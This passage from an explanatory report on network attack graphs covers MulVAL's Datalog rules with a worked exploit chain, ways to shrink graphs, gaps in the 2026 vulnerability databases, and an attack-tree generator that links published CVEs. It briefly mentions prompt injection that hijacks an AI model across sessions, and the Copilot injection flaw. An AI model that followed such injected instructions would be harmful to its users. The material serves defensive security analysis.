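They argue that the first three make little difference in practice, because a capable attacker can switch the port back and forth, restart the crashed service, or continue from a machine already compromised. They left the fourth out of their model. Their laboratory spent over a year encoding exploits from training courses for penetration testers and found none for which the assumption was less plausible than in these cases, though they called this "hardly a guarantee".

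The monotonic assumption can add attacks to the graph that are impossible in practice, but it doesn't cause the graph to miss any. Every attack that works in the state-based model also works in the monotonic one, because the monotonic model only drops conditions that could have stopped it. The assumption is a bigger problem when a defence takes something away from the attacker, such as by resetting a stolen password during the attack. It can also mislead an analyst about an AI assistant if the attacker's hidden instructions stop working when a session ends. The graph would treat control of the assistant as permanent, so an attack that needs two successful injections in separate sessions would appear to need only one.

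### MulVAL step by step

The best-known program based on this assumption is MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) built at Princeton. It describes a network in Datalog, a simple logic programming language, and uses logical deduction to work out what the attacker can do.

The input is a list of facts. A scanner on each machine reports the vulnerabilities and services it finds there, a vulnerability database supplies the effects of each flaw, and a firewall management tool can supply the permitted connections. The administrators add the user accounts and a policy saying who may access which data. For an attack on a web server and a file server, the relevant facts are these, slightly shortened:

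```
located(attacker, internet)
hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)
networkService(webServer, httpd, tcp, 80, apache)
vulExists(webServer, CVE-2002-0392, httpd, remoteExploit, privEscalation)
hacl(webServer, fileServer, rpc, 100005)
networkService(fileServer, mountd, rpc, 100005, root)
vulExists(fileServer, CVE-2003-0252, mountd, remoteExploit, privEscalation)
```

The attacker is on the internet. The network's host access control list ("hacl"), which specifies which machines may connect to which, lets internet traffic reach the web server on port 80. The program listening there, httpd, runs under the user account "apache" and has a flaw that lets a remote attacker gain its privileges. The web server may connect to the file server, where the program mountd runs as the administrator, "root", and has a similar flaw.

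MulVAL combines these facts with interaction rules. Each rule is a Horn clause, a statement that one conclusion holds if all of its conditions hold. In the notation below, the conclusion is to the left of ":-", the conditions are to the right, and capitalized words are variables.

```
Rule 1, direct access:
netAccess(A, H, Protocol, Port) :-
    located(A, Zone), hacl(Zone, H, Protocol, Port)

Rule 2, remote exploit:
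execCode(A, H, User) :-
    networkService(H, Program, Protocol, Port, User),
    vulExists(H, Vul, Program, remoteExploit, privEscalation),
    netAccess(A, H, Protocol, Port)

Rule 3, access through another machine:
netAccess(A, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(A, H1, User), hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port)
```

The attack then follows in four steps:

1. By rule 1, the attacker can send traffic to port 80 of the web server, because the attacker is on the internet and the internet can reach that port.
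2. By rule 2, the attacker can run code on the web server as "apache", because the program on port 80 has a remotely exploitable flaw.
3. By rule 3, the attacker can send traffic to mountd on the file server, because the web server is allowed to.
4. By rule 2 again, the attacker can run code on the file server as "root".

The rules are not specific to these flaws. When someone reports a new vulnerability in a network service, it becomes a fact, and rule 2 covers it without any change. The first version of MulVAL had 24 rules. Some of the other rules extend the same example to a third machine. The workstations run programs stored on the file server, so the attacker can replace one of these programs with a Trojan horse and wait for an employee to start it.

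MulVAL can show which vulnerabilities an outsider could exploit, which a list of vulnerabilities does not. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel ran it on part of a real network with 700 users, where scanners had found four vulnerabilities on the workstations. Only one of them, in a library for reading images, let an outsider break the security policy. The other three were kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit only after gaining access to the machine. The administrators patched only the library, which let them avoid restarting machines that had been running for months.

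The first version covered only 84% of the Red Hat Linux vulnerabilities that had a formal description, because it had rules only for flaws that gave an attacker extra privileges or shut down a service. It had no rules for information leaks because its database did not say precisely what information a flaw might leak. For this reason alone, it would not have covered the 2025 Copilot flaw, which discloses information.

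### The logical attack graph

The 2005 version could print individual attack paths but not a complete graph. Ou, Boyer and McQueen added one by making MulVAL write down each successful use of a rule, with its conditions and its conclusion. They called the result a logical attack graph and defined it as

$$(N_r, N_p, N_d, E, L, G)$$

$N_p$ contains the primitive facts, which come from the input, and $N_d$ contains the derived facts, which come from applying rules. $N_r$ contains one derivation node for each use of a rule. The edges $E$ run from each derived fact to the derivation nodes that establish it, and from each derivation node to the facts it needs. $L$ labels the nodes, and $G$ is the derived fact that the attacker wants to make true. The four-step attack above has seven primitive facts, four derived facts and four derivation nodes, for a total of 15 nodes and 14 edges.

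A derivation node works like an AND gate in an attack tree, because a rule needs all its conditions. A derived fact works like an OR gate, because any one derivation is enough to establish it. In the 2006 paper's example, the attacker can change files on the file server by exploiting the flaw in mountd or, if the file server allows it, by writing to a shared folder from the web server. Both ways start by taking over the web server, so the two branches share a node, and multiplying probabilities from the leaves to the root gives the wrong answer for the reasons given earlier.

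The graph can also contain loops. An attacker who is root on a machine can write to its files, and an attacker who can write to its files may be able to plant a Trojan horse and become root. MulVAL doesn't run forever on such rules, because it stores each fact it derives and never derives it again, but the graph ends up with edges that use a fact to explain itself. Deleting every edge that closes a loop isn't safe, since some may be part of a genuine attack. Ou, Boyer and McQueen proposed a test for these edges. If fact A depends on fact B, the edge between them is useless when B can't be derived without A. They left the implementation for later.

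### Three kinds of growth

A logical attack graph can grow because the network has more hosts (machines), each host has more vulnerabilities, or the analyst adds rules.

How fast the graph grows with the number of machines depends on how many machines a single rule involves. Rule 3 involves two, H1 and H2, so a network of $N$ machines has at most about $N^2$ pairs to try for each port. No other rule in MulVAL involves more than two. Each use of a rule adds one derivation node and a limited number of edges, so the graph's size grows no faster than $N^2$, as Ou, Boyer and McQueen proved. Building it takes slightly longer, about $N^2 \log N$, because the program has to look up each fact in a table.

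Their measurements roughly agree with this. In simulated networks where every machine could reach every other, the time grew faster than $N^2$ but slower than $N^3$, and 1,000 machines nearly filled their test computer's 1 gigabyte of memory. When all traffic instead had to pass through one central machine, the number of derived facts stayed the same however many machines they added, because the only route to the target went through that machine. The 2005 version, which checked the policy without building a complete graph, took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000, about four times as long.

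Adding vulnerabilities to each machine adds fewer nodes than adding machines does. Rule 2 involves one machine and one vulnerability, so its uses increase in proportion to the number of vulnerabilities, whereas in a state-based graph each new independent vulnerability doubles the number of states. Ou, Boyer and McQueen varied the number of vulnerabilities per machine from 1 to 100 and found that it affected running time most in small networks. In larger ones, the number of machines accounted for most of the running time. Logical attack graphs can therefore cope better than state-based graphs with the growing number of published vulnerabilities, provided that the records contain the facts the rules need.

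The number of rules grows most slowly, because rules describe general methods of attack. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) found 938 publications that mention MulVAL, but only 38 that add rules to it. A new rule that involves one or two machines leaves the $N^2$ limit unchanged, but one that involves three, such as a rule for relaying traffic through an intermediary, raises the limit to $N^3$. For 1,000 machines, that raises the limit from a million combinations to a billion, so one badly chosen rule can add more combinations than dozens of others.

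| What grows | State-based graph | Logical attack graph |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Exponential in the worst case | At most $N^2$ if no rule mentions more than two machines |
| Vulnerabilities per host | Each independent flaw doubles the number of states | In proportion to the number of flaws |
| Rules | New effects can multiply the states again | In proportion, unless a rule mentions more machines |

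These limits apply to the graph, not to every analysis of it. Like a small attack tree, a small graph can describe an exponential number of separate attacks. When Ou, Boyer and McQueen used the 2005 version of MulVAL to list every path in a real network of 20 machines, the list became unmanageably long. MulVAL can also assume that a program has an undiscovered flaw and check whether the network would still be safe, but this takes a lot of computation because it has to try each combination of flaws. With 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of software, trying one hypothetical flaw at a time took 12 seconds, and trying all 190 pairs took 273 seconds.

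### Making the graph smaller

Even a graph of size $N^2$ can be too large for the calculations an analyst wants to run on it. If a method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, then cutting the nodes by 94% makes it more than 4,000 times faster. In *Minimizing Attack Graph Data Structures*, Mell and Harang (2015) cut nodes by 94% and edges by 64% for an operational network of 5,968 nodes by changing how the graph represents conditions and exploits.

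Grouping connections makes an attack graph smaller. Suppose an attacker could control any of 100 office computers, and each can reach the same 50 flaws on the company's servers. Drawing an edge from each computer to each flaw takes 5,000 edges. If all the computers instead point to one node, "can reach the servers", which points to the flaws, 150 edges are enough. *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (2006) introduced a graph of this kind, the multiple-prerequisite graph, whose size grows almost in proportion to the size of a typical network. It still represents every attack, but Tayouri and colleagues note that these graphs contain many loops, which make them hard for people to read.

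Grouping similar machines can make an attack graph smaller. A company with 12,000 computers may have only a dozen kinds, and Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel suggested that a program could sometimes treat each kind as a single machine. They did this themselves in the real network, where one "workstation" stood for many. They left open when this is sound, and sometimes it isn't. For example, two laptops with identical software are different to an attacker if an administrator has saved a password on only one of them. Merging the laptops also removes any attack that moves from one to the other. Ammann and colleagues proposed merging similar vulnerabilities on a machine as well, which would hide differences in how easy they are to exploit.

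In a two-layer model, the upper layer shows which machine can attack which, and the lower layer holds a small attack tree for each machine. If 100 machines can all reach each other and each has ten flaws, a graph with a separate edge for each attacker, target and flaw has $100 \times 99 \times 10 = 99{,}000$ edges. A two-layer model needs 9,900 edges and 100 trees with ten steps each. In the simplest version, though, the upper layer shows only whether the attacker has taken over a machine. It doesn't distinguish between flaws that give access to an ordinary account and flaws that give full control, or between flaws that every machine can reach and flaws that only a few can. Analysts can restore these differences by giving a machine several nodes, but this makes the graph larger.

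A program can limit an attack graph's depth by keeping only the nodes within a fixed number of steps of the attacker, but it then loses every longer attack. In the email company, the route from the assistant to an employee's laptop and on to the database server takes three steps, so a limit of two would hide it. Eze and colleagues limit time instead, keeping the locations on any route the attacker could complete within a given number of minutes. The reduced graph kept every route that fitted within the time limit. It was 68% of the original size for a single office building, as little as 14% for an industrial complex and under 6% on average for a network of connected devices. The shortest route to the server room in the office building took 6.5 minutes, so any shorter time limit removed the most valuable target from the graph. The method also depends on the defender's estimates of how long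 each move takes.

Eze and colleagues describe two methods from 2025 that prune parts of a graph according to their importance or their place on an attack path. One, by Viticchié and colleagues, removed between 81% and 98% of redundant nodes from graphs of industrial control networks while preserving the critical paths. The risk is that the definition of "critical" may exclude an attack that scores low today but becomes the easiest one after defenders block the others.

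*Distributed generation.* Several computers can share the work of building the graph, which keeps every attack but doesn't make the graph smaller. Li and Hale split their 13.5-gigabyte state-based graph between two machines in a computing cluster. Exploring the states took 66 seconds, and adding threads on each machine shortened this phase almost in proportion. Combining the two halves took another 69 seconds, because one machine had to receive the other's results and remove the duplicates. With three and four machines, the total time went up because there was more to send and combine. Splitting the work did help with memory, since no single machine had to do all of it within its own 32 gigabytes. But each additional independent flaw doubles the number of states, so doubling the size of the cluster allows only one more.

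## What do vulnerability databases record, and what do they leave out?

MulVAL's rule for remote exploits can use a flaw only if MulVAL has data on which product the flaw affects, whether an attacker can reach it over a network, and what the attacker gains. Programs that generate attack trees and graphs look for this information in three fields of a vulnerability record. The data in these fields comes from the organisations that submit records, the NVD's analysts, and CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which sponsors the CVE programme.

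| Field | What a generator uses it for | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| CPE | Matching a flaw to the products and versions on the network | The NVD and some submitters |
| CWE | Grouping similar flaws and estimating what each one gives the attacker | Submitters, the NVD and CISA |
| CVSS vector | Working out whether the attacker needs network access, an account or a user's help | Submitters, CISA and, less often since April 2026, the NVD |

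A program can use the CPE name and CVSS vector recorded for the 2025 Copilot flaw to work out whether an outsider could attack a company, but not what the attacker would gain. The vector rates the loss of confidentiality as high but doesn't specify which data leaks, and the CWE category, injection, covers flaws with very different effects.

### Who fills in the fields

Organisations with permission to issue CVE identifiers, such as Microsoft, Oracle and GitHub, write the original records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NVD, which copies each record within about an hour, and NVD analysts then add the missing fields, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

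CPE depends most heavily on the NVD. CISA began its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024, but stopped adding CPE data that December, partly because the work took so long. NIST is now the only government source of CPE data. It also keeps the dictionary of standard product names, and vendors have to request additions by email. Some vendors try to write their own CPE entries, but even large ones struggle with the format, and NVD analysts often have to redo the work. The inspectors did not say how many CPE entries are missing or wrong.

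In a test of CVSS scoring, three specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two assigned to each flaw. The pairs produced the same vector for only 8 of the 69 flaws they managed to analyse (12%), and an AI model was about as inconsistent. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and that it double-checks every score. The test was also strict, because a vector has eight parts and a difference in any one counted as a mismatch. If the parts were equally hard and independent, a 12% match would mean that two specialists agreed on any given part about 76% of the time. But a disagreement on one part can change an attack graph. If one specialist thinks an attacker can exploit a flaw over the network and another thinks the attacker must already be on the machine, only the first specialist's graph will have an edge from the internet.

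### How fast the databases are growing

NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published a median forecast of about 59,000 CVEs for 2026, with the top of its range near 118,000 (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026). By June it expected about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). The actual total had passed 67,000 by 18 September, already exceeding both the February median and the June forecast for the full year (SC Media, *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise*, 2026).

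The number of new CVEs per month more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, according to a count by Google's security researchers reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In October the NVD added nearly 17,500, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to a Yahoo Finance count cited in International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).

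The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites an article in The Register. Yahoo Finance's count from NVD records also exceeded 100,000 by late November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 on the morning of 14 November, but at October's pace of about 560 a day it would have reached 100,000 in about four days.

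Totals for 2025 differ too. CVE.ICU has 48,150 and FIRST has 49,972. Counts may differ for several reasons:

- Identifiers that someone has reserved but not yet published are missing from the NVD, as NVD's *Vulnerability Status* explains.
- Withdrawn records stay on the CVE list under the label "Rejected", so a total depends on whether the counter leaves them out.
- The year in a CVE number can be earlier than the year of publication.
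- Counters stop at different times, and a few days now make a difference of thousands.

The total roughly doubled whichever of these counts is used. Some of the rise is because GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding records for older flaws.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The timing fits this explanation, as the sharpest growth followed Anthropic's announcement on 7 April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws on its own. Software companies also started fixing far more flaws. Business Standard (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and that a Chrome update fixed 433, up from 11 in the equivalent 2025 update. Google staff had reported 401 of the 433. Mozilla's engineers used Anthropic's models to find and fix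 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox.

Far fewer records credit AI directly. VulnCheck found 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited 442 to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. These are undercounts, because CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery. The evidence that AI is the main cause of the rise in submissions therefore comes from timing, vendors' statements and expert judgement. That evidence is strong for the months after April, but submissions were already rising by nearly a third before then. FIRST also cites the growth of software and open-source projects receiving their first serious security reviews.

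The flaws that AI finds also seem to be more useful to attackers. Half of those that Google's researchers identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers think this is largely because many people use the tools on infrastructure and security boundaries. A flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely can add more to an attack graph than one that only crashes a program, because the attacker gets a new machine to continue from.

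### What NIST stopped doing in April 2026

The NVD already had a backlog before the surge. Its contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024, and the backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025, even though NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that NIST processed at most 5,000 CVEs in any month between the lapse and the end of 2025. Processing 5,000 a month would cover less than a third of the new records in October 2026.

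On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up trying to enrich everything. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the three groups of flaws that it now prioritises:

- those in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used;
- those in software that the US federal government uses;
- those in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it.

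All other new CVEs still appear in the database, with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST has no current plan to enrich them, but anyone can request enrichment by email, and NIST will consider the request as resources allow. NIST also gave this status to the whole backlog of records from before 1 March 2026. The NVD's data feed still uses the old label, "Deferred", so programs that read the feed have to look for that instead.

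In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, the blogger Jericho (2026) recorded 123,755 unscheduled records on 15 April but only 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 77,000 had gone. NIST may have moved most of them to another status, "Modified After Enrichment". It announced that it would do this in batches for records it had marked as deferred in 2025, and the count fell in steps of roughly 19,000 or 20,000. If so, most of the missing records already had their fields, and a generator could still use them.

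NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has provided one. Under this rule, the NVD would probably show only Microsoft's score for the Copilot flaw. NIST officials told the inspectors that submitters' scores may be biased, but gave no evidence. Microsoft's score for the Copilot flaw was higher than NIST's.

Third, NIST used to re-analyse every record that was edited after enrichment, but now does so only if it learns of a change that materially affects the enriched fields. A generator may therefore be using a weakness type or version range that the submitter has since corrected.

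### The effect on an attack graph

When a record has no CPE data, a program that matches products by CPE name doesn't find the flaw. When the CWE is missing, the program can find the flaw but may not be able to determine what an attacker gains from it. Without a CVSS vector, it has to assume that the attacker can or can't reach the flaw remotely. In a graph that assumes monotonicity, removing a fact can remove attacks but never add any, so gaps in the data can only make the network look safer. Errors can make it look less safe, as when an entry lists too many versions as vulnerable and the graph includes attacks that wouldn't work.

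The gaps have a larger effect on long attack chains. As an illustration, suppose each record has all the necessary fields with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A program can then reconstruct a chain of three flaws with probability

$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

The 0.7 is assumed. If each of the three fields were present 90% of the time, independently, a record would be complete with probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, so the graph can miss most three-step chains even when each field is usually present. If the network has two such chains that share no flaw, the program finds at least one with probability $1 - (1-0.34)^2 \approx 0.57$. If it finds only one, the analyst would know that the target is exposed, but might block that chain and leave the other open.

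Independence is probably the weakest assumption. If the three flaws are in products from one vendor that always writes complete records, the chance of finding the whole chain is much higher than 0.34. NIST's priorities also make the gaps systematic, so a graph for a company that uses the same software as the federal government will be more complete than one for a company that relies on niche products. Google's researchers tracked more than 1,500 new flaws in AI-related software in 2026, about half of them in frameworks for building agents, such as Flowise and Langflow. NIST will enrich a flaw in one of these frameworks only if it falls into one of the three groups or someone successfully requests it.

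Other flaws never get a record. Cloud companies often don't request a CVE identifier when they fix flaws that AI tools find in their services. FIRST's researchers warn that no registry records the flaws in small applications that AI assistants write on demand. Weaknesses in the models themselves rarely have CVE entries either, so a generator that relies on those records will miss most of them.

### Other sources for the missing fields

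Programs can fill some gaps without the NVD. As of August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVEs included severity scores, though the share of records with scores could be higher or lower. CISA was adding scores to submissions without them. It also assigns weakness types and plans to expand a scheme that lets authorised outside publishers add data to CVE records. The European Union Vulnerability Database also uses CVE identifiers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, so a program can combine its entries with those of the NVD.

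Product names are harder to replace. A generator could match names in the description or in the submitter's product field, but the Copilot product appears as "365_copilot" in one record and "M365 Copilot" in another. Simple text matching would miss that these are the same product, and looser matching might confuse one Microsoft product with another. A generator that combines sources must also choose between them when they disagree. Always taking the highest score will overstate some risks, and taking the first available score will give results that depend on when the generator runs.

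NIST is looking for ways to automate the work. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reported that NIST held a webinar in September on enriching records with AI agents, and that it asked the public whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still enough. Automation should help with volume, but the inspectors' test gives no reason to expect AI models to score more consistently than people. CISA also published a framework in September for improving the quality of CVE records. It proposes quality measures but sets no deadlines, as a security consultant points out in IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026).

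### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

Two counts of exploited flaws rose that year. Google's researchers recorded 141 from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, which raised the monthly average from about 10.5 to 18. By November CISA had confirmed 283 for the year, against 245 in 2025, so its monthly average had risen by roughly 30%. Earlier, in July, Business Standard had reported that CISA's catalogue showed no rise despite the surge in discoveries, which Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro took as evidence against the "doom and gloom prophets".

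The increase in exploited flaws is real but much smaller than the increase in records. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has held steady, which means the number of exploited flaws doubled along with the total. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added 1,363 exploited flaws to its own catalogue during the year. VulnCheck's figure is probably higher than Google's partly because it can include flaws from earlier years. IT Pro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes a caution from Google's researchers that one attack campaign or one vendor's release schedule can shift monthly numbers this small.

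Most of the growth in monthly attacks seems to come from flaws that were already public. Attacks on flaws unknown to the vendor, called zero-days, rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Subtracting these from the monthly averages for all attacks leaves about 2.5 attacks a month on publicly known flaws in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into working attacks. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck.

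Some attacks come much sooner. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. If a generator waits for NVD analysis, its attack graph could lack the relevant edge while attackers are using it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General looked at 226 flaws that joined CISA's exploited list before NIST had analysed them, and found that NIST took longer than one weekday to finish analysing 34% of them.

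Exploitation counts also measure something different from an attack graph, which shows what an attacker could do to a particular network. Most new records describe flaws that were already in the software, so publishing them adds edges to the graph without changing the network. Updating the software removes those edges, because the new version no longer matches the CPE entry. A company that updates quickly may therefore see little lasting growth in its graph, while one with many old machines will see its graph grow with the databases.

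## How does a fragment-based generator build attack trees from database records?

*Streamlining Attack Tree Generation* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2023; presented at a conference in January 2024) describes a program that keeps attack models small by writing many small attack trees, called fragments, instead of one large graph. It then joins some of the fragments into longer attacks. Each fragment covers one product and one type of weakness, so after an update the program can rewrite only the fragments for the software that changed. The program is intended for systems whose software changes often, including self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration while running, and systems with AI components.

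The generator takes a list of CPE names, the standard names for products and versions. It doesn't use the information MulVAL also requires about which machines can connect to each other and which accounts exist, so its trees describe how someone could attack a product in general rather than a particular installation of it.

### One tree for each product and weakness

The program first writes what Pekaric and colleagues call base trees:

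1. For each product on the list, it looks up the CVE records that name the product.
2. It sorts these flaws by their CWE weakness type.
3. For each weakness type, it writes one tree. The root names the product and the weakness, and an OR gate joins the flaws.

Their example is version 1.5.99.901 of libx11, a library that Linux programs use to display windows. The program found two integer overflows, flaws in which a calculation produces a number too large for the memory set aside for it. CVE-2020-14344 has a CVSS score of 6.7 and is open only to an attacker who already has high privileges on the machine. CVE-2020-14363 scores 7.8 and requires only an ordinary account. Shortened, the tree looks like this:

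```
AttackTarget  CPE=x.org:libx11:1.5.99.901  CWE=CWE-190
              BaseScore=[6.7, 7.8]
{
  OR {
    AttackStep CVE202014344  BaseScore=6.7  epss=0.00051,
    AttackStep CVE202014363  BaseScore=7.8  epss=0.00042
  }
}
```

The program copies both flaws' scores to the root as a list, along with their CVSS vectors. An attacker would use only one of the flaws, and which one matters depends on the larger model that an analyst later attaches the tree to.

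It does not copy the EPSS values to the root. Pekaric and colleagues reason that EPSS describes a probability over time, so passing it up the tree would make no sense. For an OR gate this is too cautious. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* combines the EPSS values of several flaws by the usual OR rule for probability. For the libx11 tree, this gives

$$1 - (1-0.00051)(1-0.00042) \approx 0.00093$$

or a little under one in a thousand over 30 days. This assumes that attackers choose the two flaws independently, and it still refers to attacks anywhere in the world.

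A base tree contains about as much information as a scanner's list of flaws sorted by type. Its root names a type of flaw and a product, rather than an attacker's goal in the usual sense. The email assistant's tree started from "Read a customer's record", but the root for the 2025 Copilot flaw would be "injection in 365_copilot". An analyst would still have to work out what an attacker could achieve with that injection. The program omits any flaw that lacks CPE data or a CWE.

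A flaw with two weakness types appears in two base trees. An analyst who joined those trees with an OR gate and calculated a probability from the leaves to the root would count the flaw twice, as in the earlier stolen laptop example.

### The language of the trees

Pekaric and colleagues designed a domain-specific language, a small computer language for a single purpose, to describe these trees. Its grammar adds one option to the one-line grammar for trees with SAND gates, letting a tree also be a reference to something defined elsewhere. These references make the fragments reusable. For example, another tree can include the first step above by its name, `CVE202014344`, without repeating its description and scores.

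The language is built with Xtext, a toolkit that also generates an editor with automatic completion. The editor rejects a CPE name, a CWE number or a CVSS vector in the wrong format, even in a tree typed by hand. All the attributes are optional, so the program can still write a tree when a record is incomplete, but the grammar doesn't catch a missing vector.

A step also has a probability field, separate from its EPSS value, where an analyst could record a success rate measured in tests.

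### Joining flaws into chains

In the second stage, the program looks for chains of flaws within each product and writes them as derived trees. It finds the chains using links that MITRE records between weakness types. If one type requires another, the program joins their flaws with an AND gate, and if one type can precede another, it uses a SAND gate. Because the links connect types rather than individual flaws, the program pairs every flaw of the first type with every flaw of the second. It then repeats the process to make longer chains. The user can limit the depth of the trees, and the program prevents loops by never using the same CVE twice in a chain.

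For libx11, one result is a SAND gate over CVE-2020-14344 and CVE-2021-31535:

```
AttackTarget  BaseScore=[8.3]
{ SAND S1 { CVE202014344, CVE202131535 } }
```

The pairing can produce many trees. If a product has 20 flaws of one type and 30 of a type that can follow it, there are 600 possible pairs. A third type with ten flaws would give 6,000 chains of three. A single tree could describe all 600 pairs in 50 steps, with an OR gate over each group and a SAND gate joining them, but the derived trees in the paper show individual pairs. The depth limit reduces the number of trees by leaving out longer chains.

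AND gates are likely to be rare. MITRE's *Chains and Composites*, updated in October 2026, lists well over a hundred "can precede" links but only four weakness types that require others, with 13 links among them.

### Rebuilding a known chain

To demonstrate the program, Pekaric and colleagues used it to rebuild an attack chain that security researchers had already found in Broadcom's brcmfmac WiFi driver. CVE-2019-9500 is a heap buffer overflow, in which the driver writes past the end of a block of memory. According to its CVE record, an attacker who has taken over the WiFi chip can use it to attack the rest of the computer. An attacker who also exploits CVE-2019-9503, which allows them to bypass the driver's check on incoming data, can do so remotely.

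Given the driver's CPE name, the program found CVE-2019-9503 under improper input validation (CWE-20) and CVE-2019-9500 under heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122). It joined them with a SAND gate in the correct order, so the output matches the known remote attack. The tree leaves out the other route, in which the attacker first takes over the WiFi chip, because that isn't a flaw in the driver and has no CVE under its CPE name. A fuller tree would be SAND(OR(take over the chip, CVE-2019-9503), CVE-2019-9500).

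The demonstration shows that two database fields can be enough to recover a real chain, but it is weak evidence of how the program performs on other products. Pekaric and colleagues say they chose this driver because it involves few flaws and chains, which made it easier to present. Products with few flaws also offer few chances to produce false chains. The record for CVE-2019-9500 also mentions CVE-2019-9503 by number, so a program that searched the descriptions for other CVE numbers would have found the same chain. Pekaric and colleagues did not measure the program's speed, how many of its chains are impossible in practice, or how many real chains it misses.

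### Do linked weakness types mean linked flaws?

When MITRE records that one weakness can precede another, it means the first can directly create the conditions for the second within a piece of software. Its main example is an integer overflow in the calculation of how much memory to reserve, which causes the program to reserve too little and then write past the end of it. Both weaknesses can be parts of a single flaw. For example, CVE-2020-14344 is described as an integer overflow that leads to a heap buffer overflow, so an attacker doesn't need a second CVE to complete the sequence.

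The generator, however, treats the same link as evidence that exploiting one flaw helps an attacker exploit another. In the libx11 chain, the CVSS vectors suggest otherwise. The first flaw requires local access and high privileges, but the second can be exploited over the network without an account, so an attacker would not need the first to exploit the second.

A simple filter that discards any chain whose first flaw requires more access than its second would remove this chain. It would keep the Broadcom chain, whose two flaws have identical vectors. But the reason the second Broadcom flaw depends on the first is only in the written description, not in the vectors. To establish that dependency automatically, a program would need data on what each flaw gives the attacker and what the next one requires, which MulVAL's interaction rules express.

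The AND links have a similar problem. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another site. MITRE classes it as a composite of several weaknesses that must all be present, including a failure to check where a request came from. A particular forgery flaw already includes that failure, so joining it by an AND gate to a separate origin-checking flaw would suggest that the attacker needs both when the forgery flaw is enough.

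Some links are also very broad. MITRE's list has no direct link from CWE-20 (improper input validation) to CWE-122 (heap overflow), the two types in the Broadcom chain. It does link CWE-20 to CWE-119, a general category for memory errors that includes heap overflows, so the program presumably applies links between general categories to the narrower types inside them. Improper input validation could then precede almost any kind of memory error. This gives one chain in a small driver, but in a web browser with hundreds of memory flaws it could give a huge number of chains, most of them probably false.

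### What the average score means

At AND and SAND gates, the program gives the root the mean of the steps' scores, on the grounds that the attacker has to exploit every flaw. For example, the libx11 chain gets 8.3, the rounded mean of 6.7 and 9.8. The program keeps the CVSS vectors as a list because values such as "local" and "network" can't be averaged.

A mean is an odd measure of a chain. Adding a required step can't make an attack easier, but adding the second libx11 flaw to the first raises the mean from 6.7 to 8.3. A mean also can't exceed the score of the worst single flaw, although chains often matter because two moderate flaws together do more damage than either alone.

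FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for CVSS suggests a different method when one flaw makes another exploitable. The analyst scores the chain using the easiest access conditions and the worst impact among its flaws. In the guide's example, a remote attacker uses one flaw to run code with limited effects on a machine, then exploits a second flaw that requires a local account but gives full control. The combined vector describes a remote attack that gives full control if a user is tricked into helping.

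| Chain | Scores of the steps | Mean | Score under FIRST's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST's example | 6.3 and 7.8 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| libx11 | 6.7 and 9.8 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| Broadcom driver | 8.3 and 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

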